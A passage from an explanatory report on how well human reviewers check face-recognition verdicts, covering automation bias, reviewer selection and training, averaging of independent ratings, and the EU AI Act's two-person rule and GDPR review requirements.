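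These figures suggest that the average participant made about 3.5 errors in 40 pairs, compared with the software's two. They corrected about 1.1 of the software's errors and followed the other 0.9, but they also overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts.

Thirty-seven people did beat the software, and 15 of them made no errors at all. With only 40 pairs, some of this could be luck. If all 160 participants had been equally good, with the average rates just given, the chance of a perfect score would have been

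0.555² × 0.932³⁸ ≈ 0.02

where 0.555 is the chance of correcting one of the software's errors and 0.932 the chance of accepting one of its right verdicts. That would give about three perfect scores among 160 people, and the same method predicts about 18 who would beat the software. The real numbers were much higher, so some people probably are better at working with such a system.

People who equalled or beat the software had averaged 85.7% alone, compared with 79.2% for everyone else, and those who trusted the software more also tended to do better with it. But three people who had scored 100% alone made one, two and three errors on the pairs shown with the software's verdicts. An employer who selected the top scorers from one short test would include some who were merely lucky.

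People's ratings of their own ability did not reliably predict their accuracy. After the unaided half, they estimated their accuracy at 64% on average, when it was 82%. They expected to score only 81.5% with the software's help, although they had just read that it was right 95% of the time and could have scored 95% by copying it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that participants may have known they would overturn correct verdicts. It's also possible that they took the 95% figure less seriously than the researchers intended.

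General attitudes to AI seem to matter less than trust in the particular system. Mueller and colleagues asked people ten questions about the use of AI and found no relationship between their answers and how far they followed the software. Carragher and colleagues found that the difference between people's trust in the system and their confidence in themselves predicted who gained more, with a modest correlation of 0.32.

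Hiring people who trust machines would therefore raise a team's average score, mostly because such people copy the software's verdict more often. A company that wants only a higher score can remove the reviewer. If it wants someone to catch the software's errors, it has to measure how many wrong verdicts each reviewer corrects and how many right ones they overturn.

### A bare verdict or a score

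Mueller and colleagues used software that made no errors. Participants knew that about one pair in ten was a mismatch and that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. They judged each of 160 pairs by themselves, then saw the software's result and judged the pair again. Anyone who copied every result would have scored 100%, but no participant reached that score.

One group of 54 people saw the similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups, but the group that saw only the verdict became more biased towards answering "match" and so missed more of the mismatches. This bias developed within the first 40 pairs. It also appeared in the judgements people made before they saw the verdict on the current pair, so earlier verdicts seem to have influenced how they judged later faces. A company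 that hides each verdict until the reviewer has answered would reduce its influence on that case, but the verdict might still influence how the reviewer judges later cases.

The bare verdict may not have caused the lean. The researchers recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people at random. A third group of 111 people, who knew nothing about any software, leaned about as far towards "match" as those with the bare verdict. People tend to drift that way when mismatches are rare, so the score may have reduced a drift that would have happened anyway.

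People who saw the score became much more confident in the software's answer when the score was far from the threshold, and changed their confidence much less when it was close. People who saw only the verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount whatever the score was, so they were too confident about pairs that scored close to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend that operators always show the score.

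That is reasonable advice, but the software in this study was never wrong, so the study can't show that a score helps people catch errors. Carragher and Hancock partly tested this. Their planted errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, as close as any to the 0.50 threshold, which should have prompted people to look twice. The group with scores gained about 10 percentage points and the group without them gained 8, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje and colleagues found that scores slightly improved performance and made people more certain of their decisions, but didn't help them reject wrong verdicts.

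A reviewer can use the score as a warning only for errors close to the threshold. If a driver's brother takes the selfie and the software gives the pair a high score, the reviewer will feel reassured when he should be suspicious.

### Changing an answer under time pressure

In the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people saw the verdict before they gave any answer, so we don't know how they would have judged the same pair without it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recorded answers before and after the verdict in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw a verdict that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

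Seeing the software's verdict raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the software's own. It helped most when people had the least time. With two seconds per pair, accuracy rose from about 63% to 78%, and with ten seconds from about 68% to 80%. The verdict therefore made up for most of the accuracy people lost by seeing each pair for only two seconds.

According to the published counts, when the software's verdict was right but differed from people's first answer, they switched to it only about half the time. When the verdict was wrong, it led them to abandon many of their right answers, and their accuracy fell by 44% of its original level with two seconds per pair, 45% with five and 31% with ten. They therefore rejected wrong verdicts somewhat more often than they accepted right ones.

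People were much less likely to switch to the software's answer when they were sure of their own. When the on-screen verdict was right, people who had only guessed switched on 30% of pairs, while those who had felt "definitely" sure switched on 7%. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were almost the same (33% and 7%), so being sure made people resist good advice as well as bad. They were often sure without being right, since only 74% of their "definite" first answers were correct.

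The faces disappeared before participants gave either answer, so participants couldn't look again when the verdict surprised them. They had to choose between the software's verdict and their memory of two strangers' faces. A real reviewer can recheck details such as the ears or a scar, and might then resist more wrong verdicts. But a second look could also give the reviewer a reason to keep a wrong answer.

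The finding about time pressure is also tentative. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hua and colleagues used an easier test and found no statistically significant effect of time pressure, perhaps because people scored too high on their own to gain much from the software's help. In the later version, time pressure did not reliably make people accept more of the software's errors, but the study included only two errors per time limit and could have missed such an effect.

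### Would professional reviewers do better?

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, for whom a wrong answer had no consequences. Mueller and colleagues think border officers, who know the harm a missed impostor can do, might be less inclined to answer "match". Howard and colleagues expect forensic examiners to cope better still, since they may have months for a case and can learn how an algorithm works and where it fails.

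In most of the studies, the errors were also artificial. Fysh and Bindemann made up their software's verdicts, as did Howard and colleagues. Carragher and Hancock, as well as Hua and colleagues, took verdicts from a real system that had made no errors on the faces in question, then reversed some of them. If an experienced officer had learned that his software often misjudges tilted faces, for example, that knowledge would not help him spot planted errors.

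Kokje and colleagues dealt with this objection by using an algorithm's real errors. They ran 200 pairs of male faces through Facenet, a freely available recognition model, which made 14 errors and failed to classify two other pairs. Half of the faces came from the Glasgow collection and half from an Arab one, and 11 of the 14 errors were on Arab faces. The researchers used 192 of the pairs. In the first experiment, they told participants that verdicts in different parts of the test came from systems with 95%, 70% or unknown accuracy, but all of them came from Facenet, which was right about 93% of the time.

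As with planted errors, people in all three of the study's experiments often failed to reject wrong verdicts, and as a group they did not beat the algorithm, although some individuals did. People improved most when told nothing about the software's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock had found no reliable difference either way, so showing an accuracy figure on the review screen seems unlikely to help much.

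This makes it unlikely that planting errors caused the main results, but it doesn't show how well professionals would do. The 94 people in the first experiment were recruited from German universities. Facenet dates from 2015, and newer software may fail on different faces.

The experiments may overstate how many software errors a professional reviewer would have to correct. In the conditions meant to resemble a good system, the software was wrong on 2% to 10% of pairs, except in the study by Mueller and colleagues, where it made no errors. Carragher and Hancock report that Frontex, the EU's border agency, requires e-gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatched pairs and reject fewer than 5% of matched pairs. A reviewer who checked every result from such a gate would have very few false acceptances to find among a great many correct verdicts. Carragher and colleagues concede that the people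 who beat their software did so under "relatively favourable conditions".

The candidate-list test at the Australian Passport Office showed that professional experience doesn't guarantee good performance either. If the same holds for single verdicts, the reviewer's skill at comparing faces will matter, and job title is a poor guide to that skill. An experienced reviewer may also come to trust the software more. In the 2024 study, trust rose slightly after only 40 pairs, and nearly half of the participants who had distrusted the software said afterwards that it had helped them. With more trust, reviewers would probably overturn fewer correct verdicts and accept more wrong ones.

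### Names, documents and case information

Other things on the screen can also act like a label. Hua and colleagues list the other information on an identity document among the factors that can impair face matching. When a name matches the account and appears in the frame of a genuine driving licence, the whole case can look in order. The name and the frame are evidence about the document, but an impostor with a stolen licence has both, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether the two faces belong to one person.

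An operator could measure this influence with Howard's method. Half of the reviewers would see a set of face pairs, already known to match or not, with the name and document frame visible. The other half would see the same pairs cropped to just the faces. If the first group accepts more of both the matching and the mismatched pairs, the frame has shifted their threshold, and the operator can hide it until reviewers have compared the faces.

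Case information influences reviewers more, because it often suggests an answer. In an experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, people compared a wanted person's face with three candidates, none of whom was that person. In one task, each candidate came with a similarity score from face recognition software, and in another, with background information such as a criminal record. According to the published peer reviews of the study, higher scores made candidates look more like the wanted person but didn't change whom people identified, while background information led to more false identifications.

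This evidence is thin. Each participant did each task only once and had no special training. An anonymous reviewer of the draft objected that the effect of the background information on perceived similarity was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The faces with background information were all Black and those with scores were white, while most participants were white, so the higher number of false identifications may partly reflect the difficulty of matching faces of another race. The right person was never among the candidates, so the study can't show whether such information ever helps people make a correct identification.

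Some case information is useful. A passenger's complaint that the driver looked different from his photo is evidence of account sharing, but the company may count it twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a complaint makes it four times as likely that somebody else is using the account, and that an independent judgement that the faces differ makes it five times as likely. Together they make it 20 times as likely. But if the reviewer called the faces different only because he had read the complaint, his judgement adds nothing, and the figure is still four.

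The simplest protection is to have the reviewer compare the faces and record an answer before opening the complaint, the device records and the software's verdict. He can still revise his answer afterwards, but the company has both answers on file and can see what changed his mind.

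## Whether selection, training and combined judgements make review reliable

Hiding the software's result until the reviewer has answered keeps it from influencing his judgement but doesn't make him better at comparing faces. To improve accuracy, an employer can hire people who are good with faces, train existing staff or combine several opinions on each pair. Combining independent opinions has worked most consistently in experiments. Hiring for talent also helps, though less than an employer might expect from high test scores, and short training courses have made little or no difference.

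### Hiring people who are good with faces

Even without training, super-recognisers match strangers' faces far better than most people. Seven of them took the Australian Passport Office's candidate-list test, in which the applicant may or may not be among eight similar faces. They judged 76% of the lists correctly, compared with 46% for students and 69% for forensic examiners. On difficult pairs that also showed the body, they scored 97%, compared with 82% for students and 90% for examiners. In both tests, their lead over the students is too large to be chance, but their lead over the examiners could be chance.

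These seven had contacted a laboratory because they believed they were exceptional, and the researchers tested only those who scored at least 95% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test. An employer usually has to find such people among ordinary staff. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) describes such a search at the Berlin Police. All 17,767 officers employed in 2021 received an invitation, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five police tests using real police images. Sixty-eight of them met the laboratory criteria for super-recognisers.

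The 68 super-recognisers did better on average than the other officers on all five police tests. The gap between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of scores (the effect size), ranged from 0.42 on the first test to 1.34 on the last and hardest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average super-recogniser beat about 66% of the other officers on the first test and 91% on the last. The gap to a typical officer may be wider, because the volunteers who finished were probably better than average.

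The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well with the police images. Ramon and Vowels used a statistical model to predict from the police scores who met the laboratory criteria. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% by chance, so the two ways of choosing people agree only partly. Ramon helped to develop the police test and advises the Berlin Police, so she has an interest in showing that laboratory tests are not enough. The study did not follow the officers at work, so it can't show which test picks better reviewers.

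A single test score is also less stable than it looks. Kramer, Flanagan and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the inner crowd benefits both face and voice matching*, reanalysed the results of 50 people who took the Glasgow test twice, at least 12 days apart. The correlation between their two scores was 0.58. Somebody who scores two standard deviations above average the first time should therefore score about

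0.58 × 2 = 1.16

standard deviations above average the second time. A company that hires its top scorers can expect them to keep a little over half of their lead, even on the same test. On a real identification task, the benefit of recruiting people by standard test scores has indeed turned out to be modest. Testing candidates on several days, with pictures like those they will see at work, should give a better choice.

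A company could also copy how the Berlin police test fills its line-ups, which is with faces that a recognition program had wrongly matched to the target. An officer who does well on the test can therefore catch mistakes that the program made, which is the main skill a company wants in someone who checks software. A different program may fail on different faces, so the company would have to build the test from its own system's errors.

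### Sending reviewers on a course

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two covered how often people get it wrong.

The researchers then evaluated four of the courses. They tested trainees before and after, and compared them with people who took other training, such as a course on workplace safety.

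| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half a day with an instructor | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None on three tests |
| Three days with an instructor | 32 UK police officers and staff | Small gain on the Glasgow test, none on pairs like those in real cases |

Towler and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that the training accounts for. The effect was about 1% or less for the half-day course. For the three-day course, it was 9% on the Glasgow test and 2% on the realistic pairs, which put a good photo, such as a mugshot, beside a poor one, such as a CCTV still. The 2% could easily be chance. After three days of training, the police scored 93% on the Glasgow test but only 72% on the realistic pairs, where untrained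 students scored 71%. Studying facial features closely may not help when one image doesn't show them.

Because failing to find a benefit doesn't prove that there is none, the researchers also calculated how much better "no benefit" explained the results than "some benefit" did. It was 33 to 111 times better for the online courses and 5 to 14 times better for the half-day course. A factor of 5 is only moderate evidence, so a slight benefit from the half-day course remains possible.

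Trainees were no more accurate after the half-day course, but 93% believed they had improved, compared with 31% of people who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. An employer who judges the course by staff opinion will probably keep paying for it, and the staff may become harder to persuade when they are wrong.

More specific advice has had mixed results. Forensic examiners find the ears and facial marks most useful, so in 2021 Towler and colleagues taught people to concentrate on them, which improved accuracy. Kramer and colleagues found no improvement in a follow-up two years later. A company can give reviewers this advice at no cost, but can't yet count on it to raise accuracy.

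All eleven courses included exercises with feedback, so a few hours of feedback evidently isn't enough. Working with a better colleague may do more. Towler and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which weak performers judged faces together with strong performers and afterwards did better alone. Forensic examiners get this kind of mentoring for much longer than a course lasts. Along with any natural talent, this may help explain why they do well even though the courses don't seem to work.

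### How a forensic examiner compares two faces

Forensic examiners use a procedure that Bacci and colleagues also recommend for faces, known as ACE-V after its four steps:

1. Analysis: the examiner checks what each image shows clearly enough to compare. If that is too little, the comparison ends here.
2. Comparison: the examiner goes through a fixed list of features, such as the hairline, the folds of the ear and any scars, and notes each similarity and difference.
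3. Evaluation: the examiner weighs the similarities against the differences and reaches a conclusion.
4. Verification: another examiner checks the work.

Counting similarities in the third step would be misleading because some features are stronger evidence than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in three has earlobes of a certain shape and one in 200 has a scar through the left eyebrow. If both features appear in both images, the earlobes multiply the odds that the images show the same person by about three, and the scar multiplies them by about 200. The examiner must also consider whether ageing, lighting or the camera could explain each difference. A thinner face means little after five years, but a differently shaped ear in two clear pictures is strong evidence of two people. Examiners rarely know how common a feature is, so they weigh the evidence by judgement.

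Reviewers state their conclusion on a scale, and the choice of scale matters. The South African police use one with five outcomes: a confident match, two kinds of inconclusive result, a non-match and "impossible to analyse". Bacci and colleagues criticise the scale that experts use in England and Wales because it requires them to reach a conclusion however poor the images are.

The first strong evidence that examiners are better than other people at matching faces came in 2015. According to NIST's *Study Reveals Forensic Facial Examiners Can Be Near Perfect*, examiners from the FBI and other agencies did better on all three face matching tests than students and people who worked in face recognition without being examiners. When the researchers averaged all the examiners' ratings for each pair, the result scored 0.997 out of 1.

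In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (Phillips, White and colleagues, 2015), the examiners did not outperform the students with two seconds per pair, but they did with 30 seconds. The examiners also had less trouble with upside-down faces than the students did. Both results suggest that examiners rely more on slow, detailed comparison than on a first impression. A company that gave trained examiners a few seconds per selfie would probably waste their training.

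The 2015 test has two weaknesses. *Solving the Border Control Problem* points out that on two of the three tests, the examiners had no clear advantage over the non-examiners who worked alongside them. Presumably their lead was too small to rule out chance. Students who take part for course credit may not try very hard. The photos were also sharp and well lit and showed people looking straight at the camera, unlike many surveillance images, as David White, one of the researchers, told UNSW (2015).

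### The value of "cannot tell"

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs a yearly proficiency test for people who compare faces professionally. The 2018 test had 20 difficult pairs of faces, and participants rated each pair on a scale from −5 (different people) to 5 (same person), with 0 for "inconclusive". Researchers also tested super-recognisers, untrained people and ten freely available recognition programs on the same pairs.

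The table gives scores as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a viewer rates a randomly chosen match pair as more likely to show the same person than a randomly chosen mismatch pair. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means every match pair got a higher rating than every mismatch pair.

| Participants | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 106 untrained people | 76.2% |
| 10 recognition programs | 87.6% |
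| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories, each giving a group answer | 97.4% |

The programs, super-recognisers and individual examiners were about equally accurate, and the differences between them could be chance. But the super-recognisers' errors were more dangerous. Nearly a third were confident "same person" answers (a rating of 4 or 5) about two different people, an error the examiners never made. Police super-recognisers leaned towards "same person" even more than civilian ones did.

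Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 29 times in 320 answers (9.1%), while super-recognisers did so about twice in 740. The examiners tended to choose it for pairs that super-recognisers often got wrong, where the risk of error was highest. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast on a seven-point scale, with examiners using the whole scale and super-recognisers mostly choosing the confident ends.

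A rough calculation shows how much an employer could gain by letting reviewers decline to decide. A reviewer with the Sydney passport officers' sensitivity (a d' of 2.635) and no bias towards "match" or "non-match" would get about 9.4% of pairs wrong if he had to answer every time. The calculation compares this with letting him say "cannot tell" whenever the resemblance is within half a standard deviation of his cutoff.

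| | Wrong | Cannot tell | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 9.4% | – | 90.6% |
| May decline | 3.5% | 17.2% | 79.3% |

The reviewer's errors fall by almost two-thirds, but he leaves one pair in six undecided. That is worthwhile only if the company can do something useful with those cases, such as asking the driver for a better selfie or an identity document. If it locks the account in the meantime, "cannot tell" will feel much like a rejection to the driver. Allowing "cannot tell" also doesn't help with errors the reviewer feels sure about, like the super-recognisers' confident mistakes.

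Cautious review also takes longer. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or 26 minutes per pair, while the super-recognisers took about three minutes per pair. At those speeds, 10,000 selfies would take an examiner 4,350 hours and a super-recogniser 550. The examiners' full method is practical for a disputed deactivation or a criminal case, but hardly for a routine check.

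### Averaging independent ratings

Laboratories that gave group answers in the proficiency test did better than every type of individual participant. Nobody knows how each laboratory reached its answers, but simple averaging can produce a similar gain. In this invented example, an examiner and a program each rate four pairs from −3 (different people) to 3 (same person), without knowing the other's rating. A rating above 0 counts as a match.

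| Pair | Truth | Examiner | Program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same person | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | Same person | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Different people | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| D | Different people | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The examiner is wrong about pair B and the program is wrong about pair C, but the average is right about all four. Averaging works here because the two make their mistakes on different pairs, and the correct rating is the stronger one on both. If pair B had shown two different people, the same ratings would still have averaged 1, a false acceptance that the examiner alone would have avoided.

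Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested this on a larger scale in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people 20 pairs of faces that earlier results from people and software had shown to be very hard. Participants rated each pair on the same scale from −3 to 3. The students did the test in one sitting, and everyone else had three months. In this study, facial reviewers are professionals who do faster and less rigorous comparisons than examiners.

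| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences between the first three groups could be chance. The super-recognisers' fairly low score may be due to how the researchers chose them. Ramon and Vowels object that an above-average result on any published test was enough to qualify.

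The fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison for the face specialists than the students are, because they had the same three months and were used to careful forensic work. They still did worse than the face specialists. Part of the fingerprint examiners' lead over the students may come from a general skill at comparing images. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners did best in their own field but also beat novices in the others.

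A job title still guarantees little. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student.

Of the four algorithms in the study, the one from 2015 scored 0.68, the one from 2016 scored 0.76, and the two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. To combine judgements, the researchers rescaled the algorithms' scores to match the human ratings and took a plain average for each pair of faces.

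| Ratings averaged | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten students | 0.88 |
| Two facial reviewers | 0.93 |
| Seven fingerprint examiners | 0.94 |
| Two super-recognisers | 0.98 |
| Three super-recognisers | 1.0 |
| Four facial examiners | 1.0 |
| One facial examiner and the best 2017 algorithm | 1.0 |

One examiner with the best algorithm did better than two examiners together. The 2016 algorithm alone was no better than a fingerprint examiner, yet it added as much to a facial examiner's judgement as a second facial examiner did. This is probably because it made mistakes on different pairs, whereas two examiners find many of the same pairs hard. The 2015 algorithm was too weak to help. Adding the other 2017 algorithm to the best team did not improve it further, perhaps because both 2017 algorithms came from the same laboratory at the University of Maryland. The university was seeking a patent on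 parts of them.

A team with an AUC of 1.0 could still make mistakes. Twenty pairs are a small sample, and other pairs might have fooled it. AUC also doesn't depend on where the cutoff is. In the invented example, the examiner rated both match pairs (2 and −1) above both mismatch pairs (−2 and −3), which gives an AUC of 1, but still wrongly rejected pair B. An operator who averages ratings therefore also has to choose a good cutoff.

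### When the software is much better than the person

The 2018 algorithms were about as good as people, and so were the ten programs tested on the European proficiency test. On that test, too, mixed teams of human experts and programs almost always beat teams of only people or only programs, with AUCs from 92% to 99%. Human and program ratings of how alike the mismatch pairs looked had a correlation of −0.19, so people and programs had different weaknesses. The test had only seven mismatch pairs, but Hancock and colleagues also found little overlap in these weaknesses in their larger comparison.

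Today's leading software is much more accurate than the 2018 algorithms, and a plain average can then make the result worse. If a person and a program have sensitivities d'₁ and d'₂, make independent errors and get equal weight after rescaling, the sensitivity of the average is

d' = (d'₁ + d'₂) / √2

The combined sensitivity is higher than the program's own d'₂ only if the reviewer's d'₁ is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of d'₂. The best algorithm on NIST's kiosk photos had a d' of about 6.1, so the reviewer would need about 2.5. The Sydney officers, at 2.6, would just exceed that. The American notaries averaged 1.7, so adding an average notary would lower the combined sensitivity to 5.5 and, with a neutral cutoff, raise the error rate from about 0.11% to 0.29%.

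These figures come from different sets of photos, so they show the general pattern, not the results a particular company would get. They suggest that good software should get more weight than the person. The best weights are proportional to each one's d', which would give the notary about 22%. The combined d' would then be 6.3 and the error rate about 0.08%, slightly better than the software alone. So even a mediocre reviewer can improve accuracy a little if a formula combines the two judgements, but people who see the software's verdict and then decide for themselves tend to do worse than the software.

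The formula requires the reviewer to rate how sure he is, because an answer of only "same" or "different" leaves out the information that allowed the average to correct the errors in the example.

### Asking several people, or one person twice

Reviewers don't have to discuss a case to benefit from each other's opinions. In *Wisdom of the Social Versus Non-social Crowd in Face Identification*, Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compared pairs of people who agreed on an answer through discussion with pairs whose separate ratings were averaged. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and discussion gave no further benefit. Averages of eight people's ratings were nearly perfect. Separate ratings are also easier to organise, since two reviewers can work at different times.

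Operators often use a majority vote instead, as Uber does when three people look at a disputed case. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, found in three tests that the majority's answer was the best way to combine people, and that weighting the answers did not help. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

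0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Real errors aren't independent, because some pairs fool most people. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right about a driver and his lookalike brother, the same formula gives a majority of three a 35% chance. A panel can correct a mistake that only one reviewer makes, but it does slightly worse than a single reviewer on pairs that fool most people.

A company with only one reviewer can have that person rate each pair twice and average the two ratings. Kramer and colleagues had 52 volunteers rate the 40 pairs of the Glasgow test twice in a row. The average AUC was 0.87 the first time and 0.89 the second, but 0.92 when the researchers averaged each person's two ratings. Averaging the ratings of two different people gave 0.94, though the difference from 0.92 could be due to chance. The results were similar when people repeated the test after a week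 or more.

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had people do the same matching task three times, either in one session or over three weeks. The task had 80 pairs, according to Adelaide University's *Checking it twice*. Combining two answers from one person improved accuracy, and combining three improved it more. Waiting between attempts brought no additional benefit, which surprised the researchers. Combining different people's answers improved accuracy more than combining one person's answers.

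We would expect that difference if each rating combines a random error, which changes from one look to the next, with a personal quirk, such as paying too much attention to hair. If each has a variance of 1, a single rating has an error variance of 2. Averaging two looks by one person reduces this to 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, because the quirk remains. Averaging ratings from two people reduces it to 2/2 = 1, because their quirks also partly cancel out. A second look by the same person is still worth having if a second person isn't available, but it takes time, and these volunteers were not at the end of a long shift.

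### Changing the procedure

Neither averaging nor voting removes a bias that all reviewers share. When impostors are rare, all the reviewers tend to become more willing to accept a match, so two of them may let the same impostor through. A company could collect ratings from reviewers, average them and apply its own cutoff, making the cutoff stricter when the risk is high. Kramer and colleagues mention this advantage of rating scales.

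Two reviewers also need to work independently. The experiments on fusion averaged ratings from people who hadn't seen each other's answers, so the results support a second opinion only when the second reviewer hasn't seen the first one's answer.

In studies by Mueller and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, people judged first and then saw the software's verdict. Neither study compared this order with showing the verdict from the start. The first answer is useful mainly because the company can combine it with the software's score in a formula. A revised answer already reflects the software's verdict, so averaging it with the score counts the software twice.

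Tests of using several enrolment photos instead of one have produced conflicting results. In the three experiments of *Redesigning Photo-ID* (2014), viewers consistently did better when they compared a photo with an average of several images of the person than with a single photo. Kramer and colleagues list five later papers as finding no benefit from averages or sets of photos. One of these, *Unfamiliar face matching, within-person variability, and multiple-image arrays* (Sandford and Ritchie, 2021), found that sets could help, but only when viewers saw all the images at the same time. A company that wants to try using several photos should therefore show the old selfies beside the new one instead of behind a button.

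The case for asking the driver for a new selfie is strong but indirect. It rests on experiments in which people matched good photos far better than poor ones. These experiments don't show how many drivers would send a better picture when asked, or how many impostors would use the extra attempt. A company can count the drivers who send a better picture, but it would have to let testers pose as impostors to learn about the extra attempts.

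Some researchers also propose that different experts handle different stages. Super-recognisers would go through the results of a database search first, because they are fast and rarely miss a target. Forensic examiners, who avoid confident false matches, would then independently check the likely matches, and a second program would check the examiners' decisions. The researchers want the whole system tested on new faces before an agency relies on it.

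Another proposal is to plant pairs with known answers in the queue, which would show a company whether any of these changes works with its own reviewers and photos. For example, it could send the same 200 mismatched pairs to a single reviewer and to two reviewers whose judgements are averaged. If the single reviewer accepted 60 and the two together accepted 40, at a cutoff that accepted equally many genuine drivers, adding the second reviewer would have cut the number of accepted impostors by a third.

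## What the law asks of reviewers, and what happened in documented cases

From December 2027, EU law will require some operators to have two competent people confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. Neither this rule nor the data protection law already in force sets an accuracy standard for reviewers, and an operator can comply without adding test pairs with known answers to their queue. The two-person rule also does not cover selfie checks like Uber's. In the documented cases, people either made the mistake or failed to stop it.

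### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on certain "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The maker must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This may have little effect, since people in experiments still followed wrong labels when told to ignore them.

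The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, which means searching a database to find out who somebody is without their active involvement. The operator may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The article specifies no test or pass mark, so a company might point to a half-day course as proof of training. The half-day course that Towler and colleagues evaluated made no measurable difference to accuracy.

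How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose each reviewer performs like the Sydney passport officers, who accepted 14% of wrong pairs and 94% of right ones. If the two judge independently, they both accept a wrong pair

0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 2%

of the time, and a right pair 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 88% of the time. The operator would act on far fewer wrong identifications and miss about twice as many right ones. Now suppose the second reviewer can see the first one's "yes", and this persuades her to accept half of the wrong pairs she would otherwise have refused. She then accepts 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 57% of the pairs that the first reviewer wrongly accepted, and the two together accept

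0.14 × 0.57 ≈ 8%

That removes most of the benefit. The real figures would probably be worse in both cases, because database searches return lookalikes that fool many people. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An operator who ran the search will normally know what the software found.

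The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. People can lose their freedom over a wrong match in these areas, and the only reason the recital gives for the exception is the "specificities" of the work.

Police face a different restriction under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which forbids them to base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face search of recorded images. This may protect a suspect better than a second reviewer would, because other evidence doesn't depend on how much two faces resemble each other. But the word "solely" weakens this protection, because if a witness picks the software's suspect out of a set of photos, the police can say they have more than the match, even though the same resemblance may have misled the witness.

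Article 26 also requires authorisation within 48 hours for some of these searches, but not for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts linked to the offence. It requires operators of all high-risk systems to give their human overseers "the necessary support". The article doesn't specify what that support includes, though we might expect it to cover enough time per case and decent pictures.

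### Why selfie checks fall outside it

According to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, one-to-one verification is excluded because it is likely to have "a minor impact on fundamental rights" compared with systems that can identify large numbers of people without their involvement. That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but much less convincing for a courier who can't work until he passes the check.

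The exclusion is wide. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives examples such as logging in to a bank account, checking who is sitting an online exam, and a police officer at the roadside comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on the driver's ID card. Some database searches also fall outside the two-reviewer rule. If a stadium's entrance camera is used to find banned fans, and everybody has to step in front of it to get in, the Commission doesn't count the search as remote. If cameras in the stadium walls film an incident and the operator later searches a database for the offenders, the Commission does count the search as remote. The same software could misidentify a fan in either case, but only a fan filmed by the wall cameras would have a right to two reviewers.

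A worker's selfie check might still be high-risk, because the Act's list also includes AI used in employment. The Commission's biometric examples don't settle this. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers low-risk systems. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to help staff develop that knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. So if selfie checks are not high-risk, the Act will require very little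 of the people who review them.

### Meaningful review under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to selfie checks. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other significant effects on people. A driver who loses his account can therefore ask whether a person really took part in the decision.

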